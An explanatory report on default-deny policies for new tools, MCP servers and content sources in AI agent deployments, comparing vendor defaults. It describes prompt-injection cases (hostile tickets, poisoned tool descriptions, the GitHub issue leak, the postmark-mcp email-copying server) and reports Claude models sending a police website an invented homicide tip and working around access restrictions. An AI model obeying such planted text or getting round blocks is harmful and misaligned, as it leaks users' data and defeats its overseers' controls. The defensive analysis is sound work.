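# Default-deny policies for new data sources and tools in AI agent deployments

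## What does it mean to deny new tools and data sources by default?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a single operation, such as "search the inbox" or "send email". People can connect an agent to more tools, services and sources of text at any time, and each addition expands what the agent can do and what can influence it. Some rule has to cover new items that nobody has reviewed yet. Under a default-deny policy, the agent cannot use a new item until someone explicitly approves it.

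Suppose a company's agent reads employees' mail and a shared drive. An employee adds a ticketing system so the agent can look up customer complaints and draft answers. Months later, the vendor ships an update that lets the agent delete tickets. The company has a default for each of these changes, whether or not anyone chose it.

### How a tool call reaches a service

A language model without tools can only produce text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent takes those steps itself, in a loop. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing tools, defines the loop formally. At each step, the model produces an action from the current state of the task. If the action contains tool calls, the services behind the tools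 execute them and return results, which are added to the state the model uses to produce its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps. Whatever a tool returns can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards.

Tools usually arrive in bundles. A connector links an agent to an outside service and typically brings several tools and a body of data. The connector in the example brings tools for searching, reading and creating tickets, along with every ticket customers have ever filed. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools under this standard, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host is the application, such as a chat app or a coding assistant, that runs the agent and passes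 on its tool calls. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, illustrated these roles with a flight booking. The host is the chat platform where the user types the request, and the server is the booking system, which offers separate tools for finding flights, choosing seats, reserving and paying.

Suppose the employee asks whether a certain customer has complained before. The host asks the ticketing server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts, and the host gives the model this list along with the employee's question. The model then writes a call, consisting of a tool's name and some arguments. In the sample message that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the current version of the standard, the tool is "search" and its one argument is "otters". The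 host sends the model's call to the ticketing server, the server runs the search, and the host adds the result to the text the model is working from.

In this arrangement, the model reaches the ticketing system only through the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling connections and enforcing security policy and consent. The standard's overview says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but that the protocol itself "cannot enforce" this. Whoever builds or configures the host therefore chooses the default for new tools and data sources.

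### Three things that can be new

The most visible kind of addition is a new connector. Somebody has to install it or switch it on, which is a natural time to decide whether to allow it. That moment has become easier to miss. Errico and colleagues point out that linking two systems used to require engineers, who first read the specifications and reviewed the security properties, but end users can now connect MCP servers without one.

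A new tool can also appear inside a connector that the company has already approved, without anyone at the company doing anything. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when this happens, but only to clients (the components of the host that talk to servers) that have subscribed to them. The notice goes to software, and a person may never see it. Changes like the delete tool in the example are routine. Liu and colleagues traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 past versions and found that the average number of tools per server rose over time. The most common changes were new tools and rewritten tool descriptions. Of the tools that the servers started with, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone.

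The third kind of novelty is a new content origin, meaning a new source of text that the agent reads, such as a website, an email sender or a document's author. New origins appear constantly and without any installation, because a stranger only has to write to the company. They matter because they can carry prompt injections, which are instructions planted in content to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket containing instructions for the agent to collect the company's logs and upload them to an outside address "for analysis". A language model receives its user's request and the ticket as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one. The ticketing server may be working correctly in such a case, delivering exactly what a hostile customer typed.

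A policy can be strict about one of these and lax about another, so calling it "default-deny" is incomplete without saying what it denies. A company might require a security committee to review every connector and still let its agent read mail from anyone. MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and MCP servers, treats old and new tools differently. According to its *Tool-Level Quarantine* documentation, approving a server approves all the tools it ships with, but a tool that appears later stays blocked until someone approves it separately.

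### Four possible defaults

A default-deny policy blocks an agent from using any tool or data source until someone explicitly approves it. The list of approved items is called an allowlist. Under a default-allow policy, the agent can use any tool or data source immediately unless someone has explicitly forbidden it.

Default-ask falls between them. When the agent tries to use an unapproved item, the host pauses and asks a person whether to allow it. People sometimes confuse default-ask with default-deny because a human can end up approving the item under either policy. But under default-ask, the user usually decides in the middle of a task while the agent waits, whereas under default-deny the attempt fails and approval has to come through a separate review.

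Quarantine lets the agent use a new item, but only apart from sensitive data and powerful tools. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, sketched a design that shows how this can work. One long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and has no direct contact with the outside. For each task the system creates a temporary agent, hands it only the data that the task needs, lets it deal with the outside services, and discards it at the end. If a planted instruction captures the temporary agent, it captures something that holds little and will soon be gone. Zhang and colleagues apply the isolation to all outside services, new or old; a quarantine default would reserve it for the items that nobody has reviewed. (Usage varies here. In MCPProxy's documentation a tool in "quarantine" is one that the agent cannot use at all, which is plain denial.)

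Under any of the four defaults, the decision to allow a new tool or data source can be made once or at every call. A review happens once, on admission, and places the new item in a trust class. Per-call decisions are made by a person who answers a prompt or by an automated reviewer, a model that judges each call as it is made. The two approaches can overlap. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) describes a chat application called 5ire that asks before a tool runs and offers the answers "always", "never" and "only once". A user who picks "always" admits the tool for future calls as well as the current one.

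Majeed and colleagues also measured how common each arrangement is among 1,723 open-source MCP hosts from GitHub. They classified each host's controls using a language model, which they checked against hand-labelled samples. Of these hosts, 77.2% had a list or switch, set in advance, that determined which servers or tools were active. Only 37.2% could hold a tool call until the user approved it, and 20.0% had neither control, so the model's request alone was enough to run any connected tool. The 77.2% includes any host with a user-controlled switch that could turn a server or tool off, even if all its switches start on, so it does not measure how many hosts deny by default.

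Even if someone approves access only once, the host must check that every call matches what they approved. An allowlist that the host consults only at installation would not block the delete tool.

### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The reasoning behind default-deny comes from the earlier problem of keeping users of a shared computer out of each other's data. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing such protection in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, the system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions.

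They argued in part that a cautious designer should have to explain why an object should be accessible, rather than why it should be closed. They also argued that in a large system some objects will get too little thought, and denying access to those is safer. An agent whose connectors add tools every few months fits that description well.

Their strongest argument is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, and normal use may never reveal it. Suppose the company's administrator keeps a list of permitted ticketing tools and misspells the one that creates tickets. The agent cannot create tickets, somebody complains that morning, and the administrator fixes the list. Now suppose the administrator keeps a list of forbidden tools and misspells the delete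 tool. Everything works as before, so nobody notices the error until the agent deletes something.

The argument applies to agents with some qualifications. It assumes that a person notices the refusal, but with an agent the model receives it first, and the host determines how visible it is to people. Errico and colleagues list retrying blocked operations by other routes among the risky behaviors of agents. An agent that cannot create a ticket might email the customer instead and report the job as done, and the misspelled entry could then remain for quite a while.

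The argument also concerns mistakes in the mechanism and is weaker against mistakes of judgement. A reviewer who approves a malicious server has granted access by mistake, and that error is as easy to miss as any gap in a list of exclusions. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles were not absolute rules and served best as warnings. Another of their principles, "psychological acceptability", is that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. Zhang and colleagues write that people tend either not to adopt security mechanisms that burden them too much or to switch them off.

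The related principle of "complete mediation" requires a check of every access to every object, so it bears on whether to decide once or at every call. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and insisted that remembered results be updated when authority changes. An approval given to the ticketing server in spring is one such remembered result. The check at each call can be automatic, since a person could not review every call at the pace an agent works, but the record behind it must still be accurate.

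### The four defaults in the ticketing example

The table below applies each default separately to the new server, to a ticket from an unknown customer and to the delete tool.

| Default | An employee adds the ticketing server | A ticket arrives from an unknown customer | The server gains a delete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | The agent cannot use the server until a reviewer approves it | The host withholds the text from the agent until someone approves the sender | The older tools go on working; any call to delete fails until a reviewer approves the tool |
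| Ask | The agent's first call pauses until the employee answers | The host asks before it passes the text to the agent | The agent's first attempt to delete pauses until the employee answers |
| Quarantine | The agent can use the server in a separate session, without mail or the shared drive | A separate agent, with no powerful tools and no private data, reads the ticket | The agent can call delete only on a test copy of the tickets |
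| Allow | The server works at once, alongside mail and the shared drive | The text joins everything else the agent is working from | The agent can delete tickets from the day of the update |

Denying the delete tool in the last column causes little disruption, because employees have managed without one for months and can wait a little longer. Denial does more harm in the middle column, since a support desk can't do its job if it refuses to read tickets from people it hasn't dealt with before. The company could reasonably deny new tools, ask about new servers and quarantine text from strangers in the same deployment.

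The top row also assumes that the allowlist records individual tools, so that the delete tool counts as a new item and the host blocks it. If the allowlist records only "ticketing server", the delete tool is covered by an approval given months earlier, when nothing on the server could delete. The company would still describe its policy as default-deny, but the agent could delete tickets on the day of the update, as in the bottom row.

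## What can go wrong when something new is trusted automatically?

The ticketing vendor meant no harm by adding a delete tool, and anyone at the company could have seen it in the tool list. Other new items can be much worse. Errico and colleagues describe three types of adversary: outsiders who plant instructions in data the agent reads, suppliers who publish malicious servers or corrupt good ones, and the agent itself, which can do damage through well-formed tool calls while pursuing an ordinary task. Blocking unreviewed items works well against some of these threats but does little to stop the others.

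### Malicious and compromised servers

Anyone can publish an MCP server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were over 16,000 public servers in August 2025, most of them written by community developers. The sites that list them did not yet have robust auditing. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry required publishers only to prove that they owned a code repository or a web domain. Nobody reviewed the code or scanned it for malware, though users could easily assume that somebody had.

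A server's name is a poor guide to who wrote it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between "paypal-mcp-server" and "official-paypal-server", only the first of which is genuine. People face the same problem. When Errico and colleagues were writing, Slack had no official MCP server, but two unofficial packages had names that suggested they were official.

A malicious server on the user's machine can do damage before the agent calls any tool. Installing the server runs its code with all the user's permissions, and in late 2025 popular hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor did not isolate that code by default. Zhao and colleagues note that most hosts also restart a configured server at every launch without asking again. A host that blocks calls to unapproved tools but lets employees install any server therefore acts too late to prevent this damage.

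Default-deny stops a malicious server if the rule covers installation and the reviewer recognises the server as malicious. Recognising one is hard. Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker could generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost, and the scanners they tested were not good enough at detecting them. Still, a reviewer only has to examine the few servers that employees ask for, because the policy blocks the thousands of others without review.

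Security researchers describe a package called postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server in real use. Postmark, an email service for businesses, publishes the code of its own MCP server on GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a developer copied this code and released it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a line that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email, while the agent received only confirmation that the email had been sent. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

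The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi calls this guesswork, and it sells products that block such packages. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. This doesn't fit very well with Koi's account of the case as a warning about tools that people come to trust over months before they turn malicious. The public malware database OSV listed the package on 26 September in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this didn't remove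 it from machines that already had it.

Checking the publisher would have shown a reviewer that the package did not come from Postmark, but a reviewer who read only the code of an early version would have found a working copy of Postmark's own and had little reason to refuse it. If the allowlist then records only the name "postmark-mcp", the earlier approval also covers version 1.0.16, and automatic updating, which Errico and colleagues call common practice, installs it without anyone deciding to. A list of individual tools would probably have missed the change as well. Koi reports that only the extra line changed, so the server would have offered the host the same email tool as before.

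Errico and colleagues recommend approving one fixed version and repeating the full review before any update. That would have held back version 1.0.16 until it was reviewed, but the reviewer would then have had to spot a single new line well over two hundred lines into the code. The approach also works only for code that the company holds itself, because the operator of a remote server can change how the server behaves without giving anyone a new version to compare.

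Honest suppliers make mistakes too. A bug in Asana's MCP server exposed data across different customers' accounts, and a reviewer would have had good reason to approve that server, since Asana itself supplies the service. Default-deny would have protected better against a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with over 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on any machine that connected to it. An agent that can reach only approved servers would be unlikely to connect to a malicious one.

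### Misleading tool descriptions

The server's developer writes the tool descriptions that the host passes to the model, and the model can mistake an instruction hidden in a description for a legitimate rule for using the tool. In an example from Errico and colleagues, the description tells the agent to "verify permissions" first by reading a file of cloud passwords and sending it to a diagnostic tool. Many hosts did not show descriptions to users by default, so the person who installed the server might never see the instruction.

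A tool's description enters the model's context when the host loads the list of tools, so it can influence how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never calls that one. A default-ask policy that requests approval only at the first call is too late to prevent this. Default-deny works if the host keeps the descriptions of unapproved tools out of the model's context, as well as refusing calls to them, and if the reviewer reads the same text that the model will receive.

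Reviewers would find it hard to object to some misleading tool descriptions. The taxonomy by Zhao and colleagues includes descriptions that induce the model to pick one tool over its competitors, and others that lead it to hand over more information than the tool needs. A reviewer could mistake the first for ordinary marketing and the second for poor design. Descriptions may also change after approval. Liu and colleagues found that rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes in their history of MCP servers.

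A tool with a harmless description can also return harmful results. Errico and colleagues built a remote server with two tools, one that looked up software documentation and one that accepted feedback. Both sounded harmless, and the first was useful. When an agent sent feedback, the server returned an acknowledgment, followed by a claim that the company's IT department required further details, including configuration files that often contain passwords. The response included instructions to collect these details with any available tools and send them as more feedback. A reviewer could not have discovered this by reading the descriptions, and cannot inspect the code of a remote server. They would have to try the tool and happen to trigger the bad response.

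### Dangerous tools that arrive in an update

A legitimate server can become dangerous just by adding tools. In November 2025, Errico and colleagues reported that GitHub's official MCP server offered over 90 tools. Some only read information, such as proposed code changes, while others could delete files or the logs of automated jobs. The tool definitions took up more than 46,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, so few users are likely to read them all before connecting.

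Errico and colleagues also stated that almost all hosts enabled new tools as servers added them, without the user's awareness or approval. They were describing hosts at the time and gave no count, so the claim may be out of date. Majeed and colleagues counted lists and switches in open-source hosts, but a host can have one and still enable tools that appear later, so their count does not show whether the claim still holds. MCPProxy blocks new tools until someone approves them, which shows that a different default is feasible.

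Default-deny closes this route most cleanly. Because the supplier is honest, the new tool appears in the tool list under its own name, and the host only has to compare that list with the approved one. Errico and colleagues say the agent should then get an explicit reply that the tool is unavailable, and no data from the service behind it. The user should see a notice that the agent tried to use an unapproved tool, and an administrator should be able to inspect the tool and decide whether to approve it. The notice addresses the earlier concern that a refusal might reach only the model.

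The comparison fails when a single approved tool already covers almost everything. Snowflake, a company that hosts business databases, offers an official server with a tool that runs any database query the agent writes, so the agent can do new things without anyone adding a tool. Errico and colleagues recommend that companies build narrower tools, such as one that returns the revenue for a given month. An allowlist entry for that tool gives a fair idea of what the agent can do, which an entry for "run a query" barely does.

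### Tools that are safe alone and harmful together

A reviewer can find nothing wrong with any individual tool and still approve a dangerous combination. The best-known example is the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, takes in text that strangers can write, and can send information out. Someone who plants instructions in that text can use the agent to fetch the data and send it to them. The support company's agent is exposed to this attack once it can read customers' tickets, open the shared drive and send email, even though each of those permissions is sensible to approve.

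Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated the pattern with GitHub's official server. The researchers used an account with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an "issue" to report a problem with a public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in an issue on this one. The owner then asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted instructions, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

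The repositories were set up for the demonstration, so no outsider lost anything. Anthropic has since replaced the model, and one successful attack is little evidence of how often the same trick would work now. But every tool involved was genuine and worked as intended, and Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to fix. A default-deny policy that had approved the server would not have stopped the attack, because that one approval let the agent read private data, read text written by strangers, and send data out. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call by default, but the researchers noted that many users had already chosen "always allow".

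Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposed a rule that confines an agent to one repository per session. The rule blocks the path between the private repository and the public one without judging whether a text is hostile, so it would work however well an attacker disguised the instructions. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a narrower protection, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. This protects valuable data, but the scan would presumably have missed most of what leaked in the demonstration, including a salary.

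Two tools can be harmful in combination even when no private data or message from a stranger is involved. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool blocks anything on a list of dangerous commands, such as deletion. But it checks only the command it receives, so an agent can use the other tool to write a dangerous command into a file and then run the file.

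Zha and colleagues searched for such chains automatically in 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They assumed that the servers were honest and looked only at combinations within a single server. Their system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved a chain of tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, so their number does not show how common real flaws are. The researchers then tested a sample of reports from 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 that involved chains. When they ran only the final tool of each confirmed chain, none of the harmful effects appeared, so a reviewer who tested those tools one at a time would have missed the flaws.

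Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. The servers in that collection averaged about nine tools, which make 36 pairs. Ninety tools make 4,005 pairs, and one more tool adds another 90. These counts exclude chains of three and combinations across servers. Default-deny helps indirectly by keeping the number of tools down. It can help more if the reviewer checks what the agent can already access. For example, the support company could approve the ticketing server only for agents without access to the shared drive.

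Once the agent can read the tickets, however, the allowlist doesn't control what they contain. An approved mailbox can likewise deliver a hostile email, because the tool and the connector are both on the list and only the text is new. Stopping such an attack requires a rule based on where content comes from, such as labeling text from strangers as untrusted and restricting what the agent may do after reading it.

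### Agents that go where nobody sent them

Some harm involves no attacker. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

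According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police first learned of it from Anthropic in October, more than eleven weeks later, and called the delay "unacceptable".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of exclusions and predicted that it could stay hidden in normal use. In this case, the test carried on normally and nobody noticed the gap for weeks.

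A list of approved websites would have kept the model off the police site, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a test on random pages. A better policy would have allowed reading anywhere and denied every submission except on approved sites. The host would have to enforce that distinction itself, because an allowlist of tools can't separate reading pages from filling in forms if the agent does both through the same browser tool.

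The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so readers can't tell how often they happen.

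Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", in which a model unable to complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This supports the earlier concern that a blocked agent will try another route, and a rule that covers one tool but leaves an equivalent one open gives it that route. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior, which amounts to denying every destination.

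The block also has to actually be in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but had one because of a misconfiguration.

### What default-deny stops

The table assumes that the company reviews new items before use and that the host really does refuse everything else.

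| Route to harm | Does default-deny stop it? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A new server is malicious | Yes, if the rule covers installation and the reviewer recognises the threat | A server disguised well enough to pass review |
| An approved server turns malicious | Only if the approval covers one fixed version | A small change that the next review misses, or any change on a remote server |
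| A tool's description misleads the model | Yes, if the host withholds the description until a reviewer has read it | Instructions in the results of an approved tool |
| An honest server adds a dangerous tool | Yes, if the list names individual tools | A broad tool that could already do the same thing |
| Approved tools do harm together | Seldom, though fewer tools make fewer combinations | Any combination that nobody examined |
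| An approved mailbox or repository delivers hostile text | No | The text, and whatever the agent's tools then allow |
| The agent acts on a site that nobody approved | Yes, if the host enforces a list of sites or of permitted actions | Harmful actions on approved sites |

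## What do the major agent platforms do when a connector or action is new?

A company that buys its host from a vendor also gets the vendor's defaults, which apply until an administrator changes them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic set different defaults for new connectors and tools, and each is stricter with some customers than with others. OpenAI calls a connector an "app", and both OpenAI and Microsoft call a tool an "action".

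### Who has to switch a new connector on

OpenAI's default for new apps depends on the ChatGPT plan. In Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organisations and for education, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. In Business, the plan for smaller companies, apps are on unless an administrator switches them off. If the support company had a Business plan, the employee could sign in to the ticketing system and start work, whereas on an Enterprise plan an administrator would normally have to enable the ticketing connector first.

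Despite the Enterprise default, a new workspace (the organisation's shared account) starts with a selected set of apps already on. An administrator who wants to review every connector has to review those first.

OpenAI also offers plugins, which can bundle apps with "skills", or written instructions for a task. An employee who installs a plugin doesn't automatically get access to its apps, because administrators control that separately. But if a plugin contains only skills and an administrator enables it for the workspace, eligible members can use it even when their role shows it as disabled.

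Anthropic lets an employee use a connector only when three conditions are met, which it calls the organisation gate, the role gate and the member gate. An Owner (the most senior kind of administrator) must add the connector to the organisation, the employee's role must include it, and the employee must sign in to the outside service with their own account. Signing in this way also limits Claude to the files and records that the employee can open.

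By default, nobody on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can use a connector until an Owner adds it for the organisation. On Team, members can ask an Owner for a connector by default, while on Enterprise an Owner has to turn requests on first. The Owner can approve a request, decline it, or decline it and prevent anyone else from asking for the same connector. People on the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) have no administrator and add connectors themselves.

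On Enterprise plans, the role gate applies to members whose access comes from custom roles. It has its own defaults, described in Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*. A new role starts at "Needs approval" for every connector, so the employee confirms each call. Roles that existed before Anthropic introduced these permissions started at "Always allow", so that nobody lost access when the permissions changed. An older organisation can therefore have looser settings than a new one on the same plan.

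When an Owner adds another connector later, the "All connectors" row in each role's settings determines that role's access to it. If the row has a single level, the new connector gets the same level. If the row says "Custom", the new connector stays blocked for that role until an administrator sets it. Anthropic thus allows the default at this gate to be allow, ask or deny, but only for connectors that have already passed the first gate.

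Blocking a connector in one role doesn't always stop an employee from using it, because another of their roles may allow it. If an employee has several roles, Anthropic takes the most permissive role setting for each tool, then applies either that or the organisation's own setting, whichever is stricter. An administrator who wants to be sure that nobody can delete tickets should therefore block the ticket-deletion tool for the whole organisation.

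Organisations can also remove the member gate. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* introduces a way for an administrator to authorise a connector once, through the system that manages employees' logins. Everyone in scope then has the connector at their first login. Anthropic's reason is that administrators otherwise can't guarantee that a connector works for the people who are supposed to have it. However, a mistake at the first two gates then reaches the whole group at once, because employees no longer decide individually whether to connect.

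Microsoft made the opposite choice for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, which uses default-allow at least for connectors that Microsoft publishes. In 2026 Microsoft gave Copilot users "federated" connectors, which fetch live data from outside services without copying it into Microsoft 365. Microsoft lists Notion, HubSpot and Google Calendar among the services, and the connectors are on by default for an organisation. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026), a post on a blog for administrators, adds that the default includes any connectors Microsoft publishes in future.

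Microsoft presents these connectors mainly as a convenience. A sales manager can get current customer information from Copilot, and organisations in healthcare or finance can keep restricted records in their original system. Microsoft also builds and maintains the connectors with the companies whose services they reach. This is reasonable protection against an impostor like postmark-mcp, but not against hostile text in a shared Notion page.

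Administrators could reverse the default for all federated connectors with a command-line switch, but Microsoft has retired that switch. According to itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers, the connectors have followed the general "Allowed agent types" setting since 5 October 2026. Microsoft told administrators to review that setting beforehand and said its existing configuration and default would apply to organisations that did nothing, but the notice did not specify what the default allows. Administrators who had used the switch to keep new connectors off and missed the notice may no longer have that protection.

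### How Power Platform quarantines new connectors

Power Platform is Microsoft's set of tools for building apps, automated workflows ("flows") and agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls the people who build them "makers". Many makers are ordinary employees, so administrators use data policies to limit which connectors makers can combine.

A data policy sorts connectors into three groups: Business, Non-Business and Blocked. Makers can't use Blocked connectors. They can use Business and Non-Business connectors, but can't combine the two kinds in the same app or flow. In the example from Microsoft's *Connector classification*, an administrator puts SharePoint (document storage) and Salesforce (a customer database) in Business, and Gmail in Non-Business. A maker can then build an app or flow that moves data between SharePoint and Salesforce, but not one that uses both SharePoint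 and Gmail.

When Microsoft adds a connector, the policy places it in a default group, which is Non-Business unless an administrator has changed it. Makers can use the new connector immediately, but it is quarantined, in this report's sense, because they can use it only in apps and flows that contain no Business connectors. The support company could try a new ticketing connector on its first day without giving the experiment access to the documents in SharePoint. After a review, the administrator would move the connector to Business or Blocked.

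Microsoft lets administrators make Business or Blocked the default group but tells them not to. It wants new services left in Non-Business until the organisation has evaluated the implications of sharing business data with them. This is a good reason to keep new connectors out of Business but a poor one to keep them out of Blocked, since a blocked connector can't receive business data either. The advice makes more sense if Microsoft also wants makers to be able to use new connectors immediately, though it doesn't state that reason on the page.

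Even a Blocked default wouldn't block every new connector. Microsoft doesn't let data policies block a number of core connectors, including Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, to keep the platform's main uses working. If it adds another such connector, the policy puts it in Non-Business even when the administrator has set the default to Blocked.

The quarantine also depends on an administrator first moving the company's important connectors into Business. In a new policy, every connector starts in Non-Business, so SharePoint can exchange data freely with a connector that appeared yesterday. Even after the move, a new connector shares its group with every other connector that nobody has sorted, and some of those may be able to send messages or hold more important data than anyone realised.

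Makers can build custom connectors to reach services that Microsoft's catalogue lacks. In an organisation-wide policy, the default rule for these connectors is "Ignore", which leaves the decision to other policies. If no other policy has a rule for a custom connector, makers can combine it with both Business and Non-Business connectors. A connector that an employee wrote last week could therefore have fewer restrictions than a new one from an established supplier.

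### Microsoft's moves towards blocking

In 2022 Microsoft introduced a stricter default for two of its US government clouds, GCC High and DoD (Department of Defense). New connectors would be off until an administrator reviewed and authorised them, while existing connectors stayed on. Microsoft's *New connectors disabled by default in GCC High and DoD* explains that without this default, makers could use a new connector immediately, so administrators had to watch constantly for additions and update their policies afterwards, or makers might accidentally send data out. Microsoft considered that arrangement unacceptable where federal rules required strict compliance.

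The explanation applies to every Power Platform customer, not only the government. Any administrator who relies on the standard settings has to keep track of new connectors that makers can already use. Microsoft evidently thought other customers could accept the quarantine or the extra monitoring.

Microsoft next introduced "advanced connector policies", an allowlist that any customer could choose. The policy drops the Business and Non-Business groups and blocks every connector that isn't on the administrator's list, including connectors that Microsoft adds later. Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* says that the old division, which had served as a quarantine, "wasn't deemed effective in policy management", but it doesn't explain what had gone wrong or give evidence.

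When Microsoft announced the finished version in June 2026, it gave the growth of agents as the reason. It wrote that an organisation with a few dozen "environments" (separate spaces for building and running apps) two years earlier could now have thousands. Administrators also had to govern individual actions and MCP servers inside connectors, because AI tools were using them. Sorting each new arrival by hand becomes harder as the number of environments grows and there are more actions and servers to govern.

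Microsoft's default-deny policy is off until an administrator activates it, so a customer who does nothing keeps the quarantine. The policy's list initially allows the core connectors that older policies couldn't block. Administrators can remove these connectors, though in some environments only if the customer has Microsoft's "Managed Environments" feature.

Microsoft advises administrators to check an inventory of the connectors that existing apps, flows and agents use before they activate the policy. Skipping this step could stop an automated process that somebody depends on. Microsoft then recommends testing the policy in one environment and building up the list of allowed connectors from there. Since new connectors remain blocked, it also advises administrators to plan regular reviews of the list.

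It is unclear whether customers can currently use the finished version. An early Microsoft plan set general release for August 2025, and a later notice, copied by itelio, postponed it to 30 November 2025. The June 2026 notice, also copied by itelio, gave a date of 4 June 2026, and Microsoft's monthly update confirmed the release. But itelio's copy now begins with an update saying that the feature "has been disabled" and that Microsoft will announce a new date.

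If the copy is accurate, Microsoft released the policy and then withdrew it. The update is undated and gives no reason, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained the decision publicly. It is unclear whether the withdrawal affected customers who had already activated the policy, or whether those customers could go back to the preview version. Administrators would have to check the settings in their own accounts before relying on the policy.

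### New tools inside an approved connector

OpenAI gives administrators a "New actions" setting for updates like the one that added the delete tool. They can enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Cassidy, a smaller platform, offers the same three choices and describes the strictest as leaving every new action off "until you review it".

Under the first choice, the agent could start deleting tickets on the day of the update. Under the second, it could use a new search tool immediately but not the delete tool, which changes data. The third would hold back both. The second choice is attractive because many new tools only look things up, but it depends on someone correctly labelling each tool as reading or writing. It also allows tools that bring in text from strangers, since fetching a web page or a ticket counts as reading.

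"Disable new actions" applies only to actions introduced after the setting is chosen. Actions a company already uses have their own switches. This lets an administrator keep a connector as it was when they reviewed it, without disrupting the work employees do with it. The name can mislead an administrator who learns about the delete tool a week after it arrived and chooses "Disable new actions" in response. The tool is already on, so it stays on until the administrator switches it off separately.

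OpenAI describes the three choices but doesn't say which is the default. A recent change to its Google Drive connector suggests how it handles large additions. OpenAI merged its separate connectors for Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides into the Google Drive one, which gained all their tools. These tools are on by default in ChatGPT Business but off in Enterprise and Edu until an administrator enables them. New connectors follow the same defaults.

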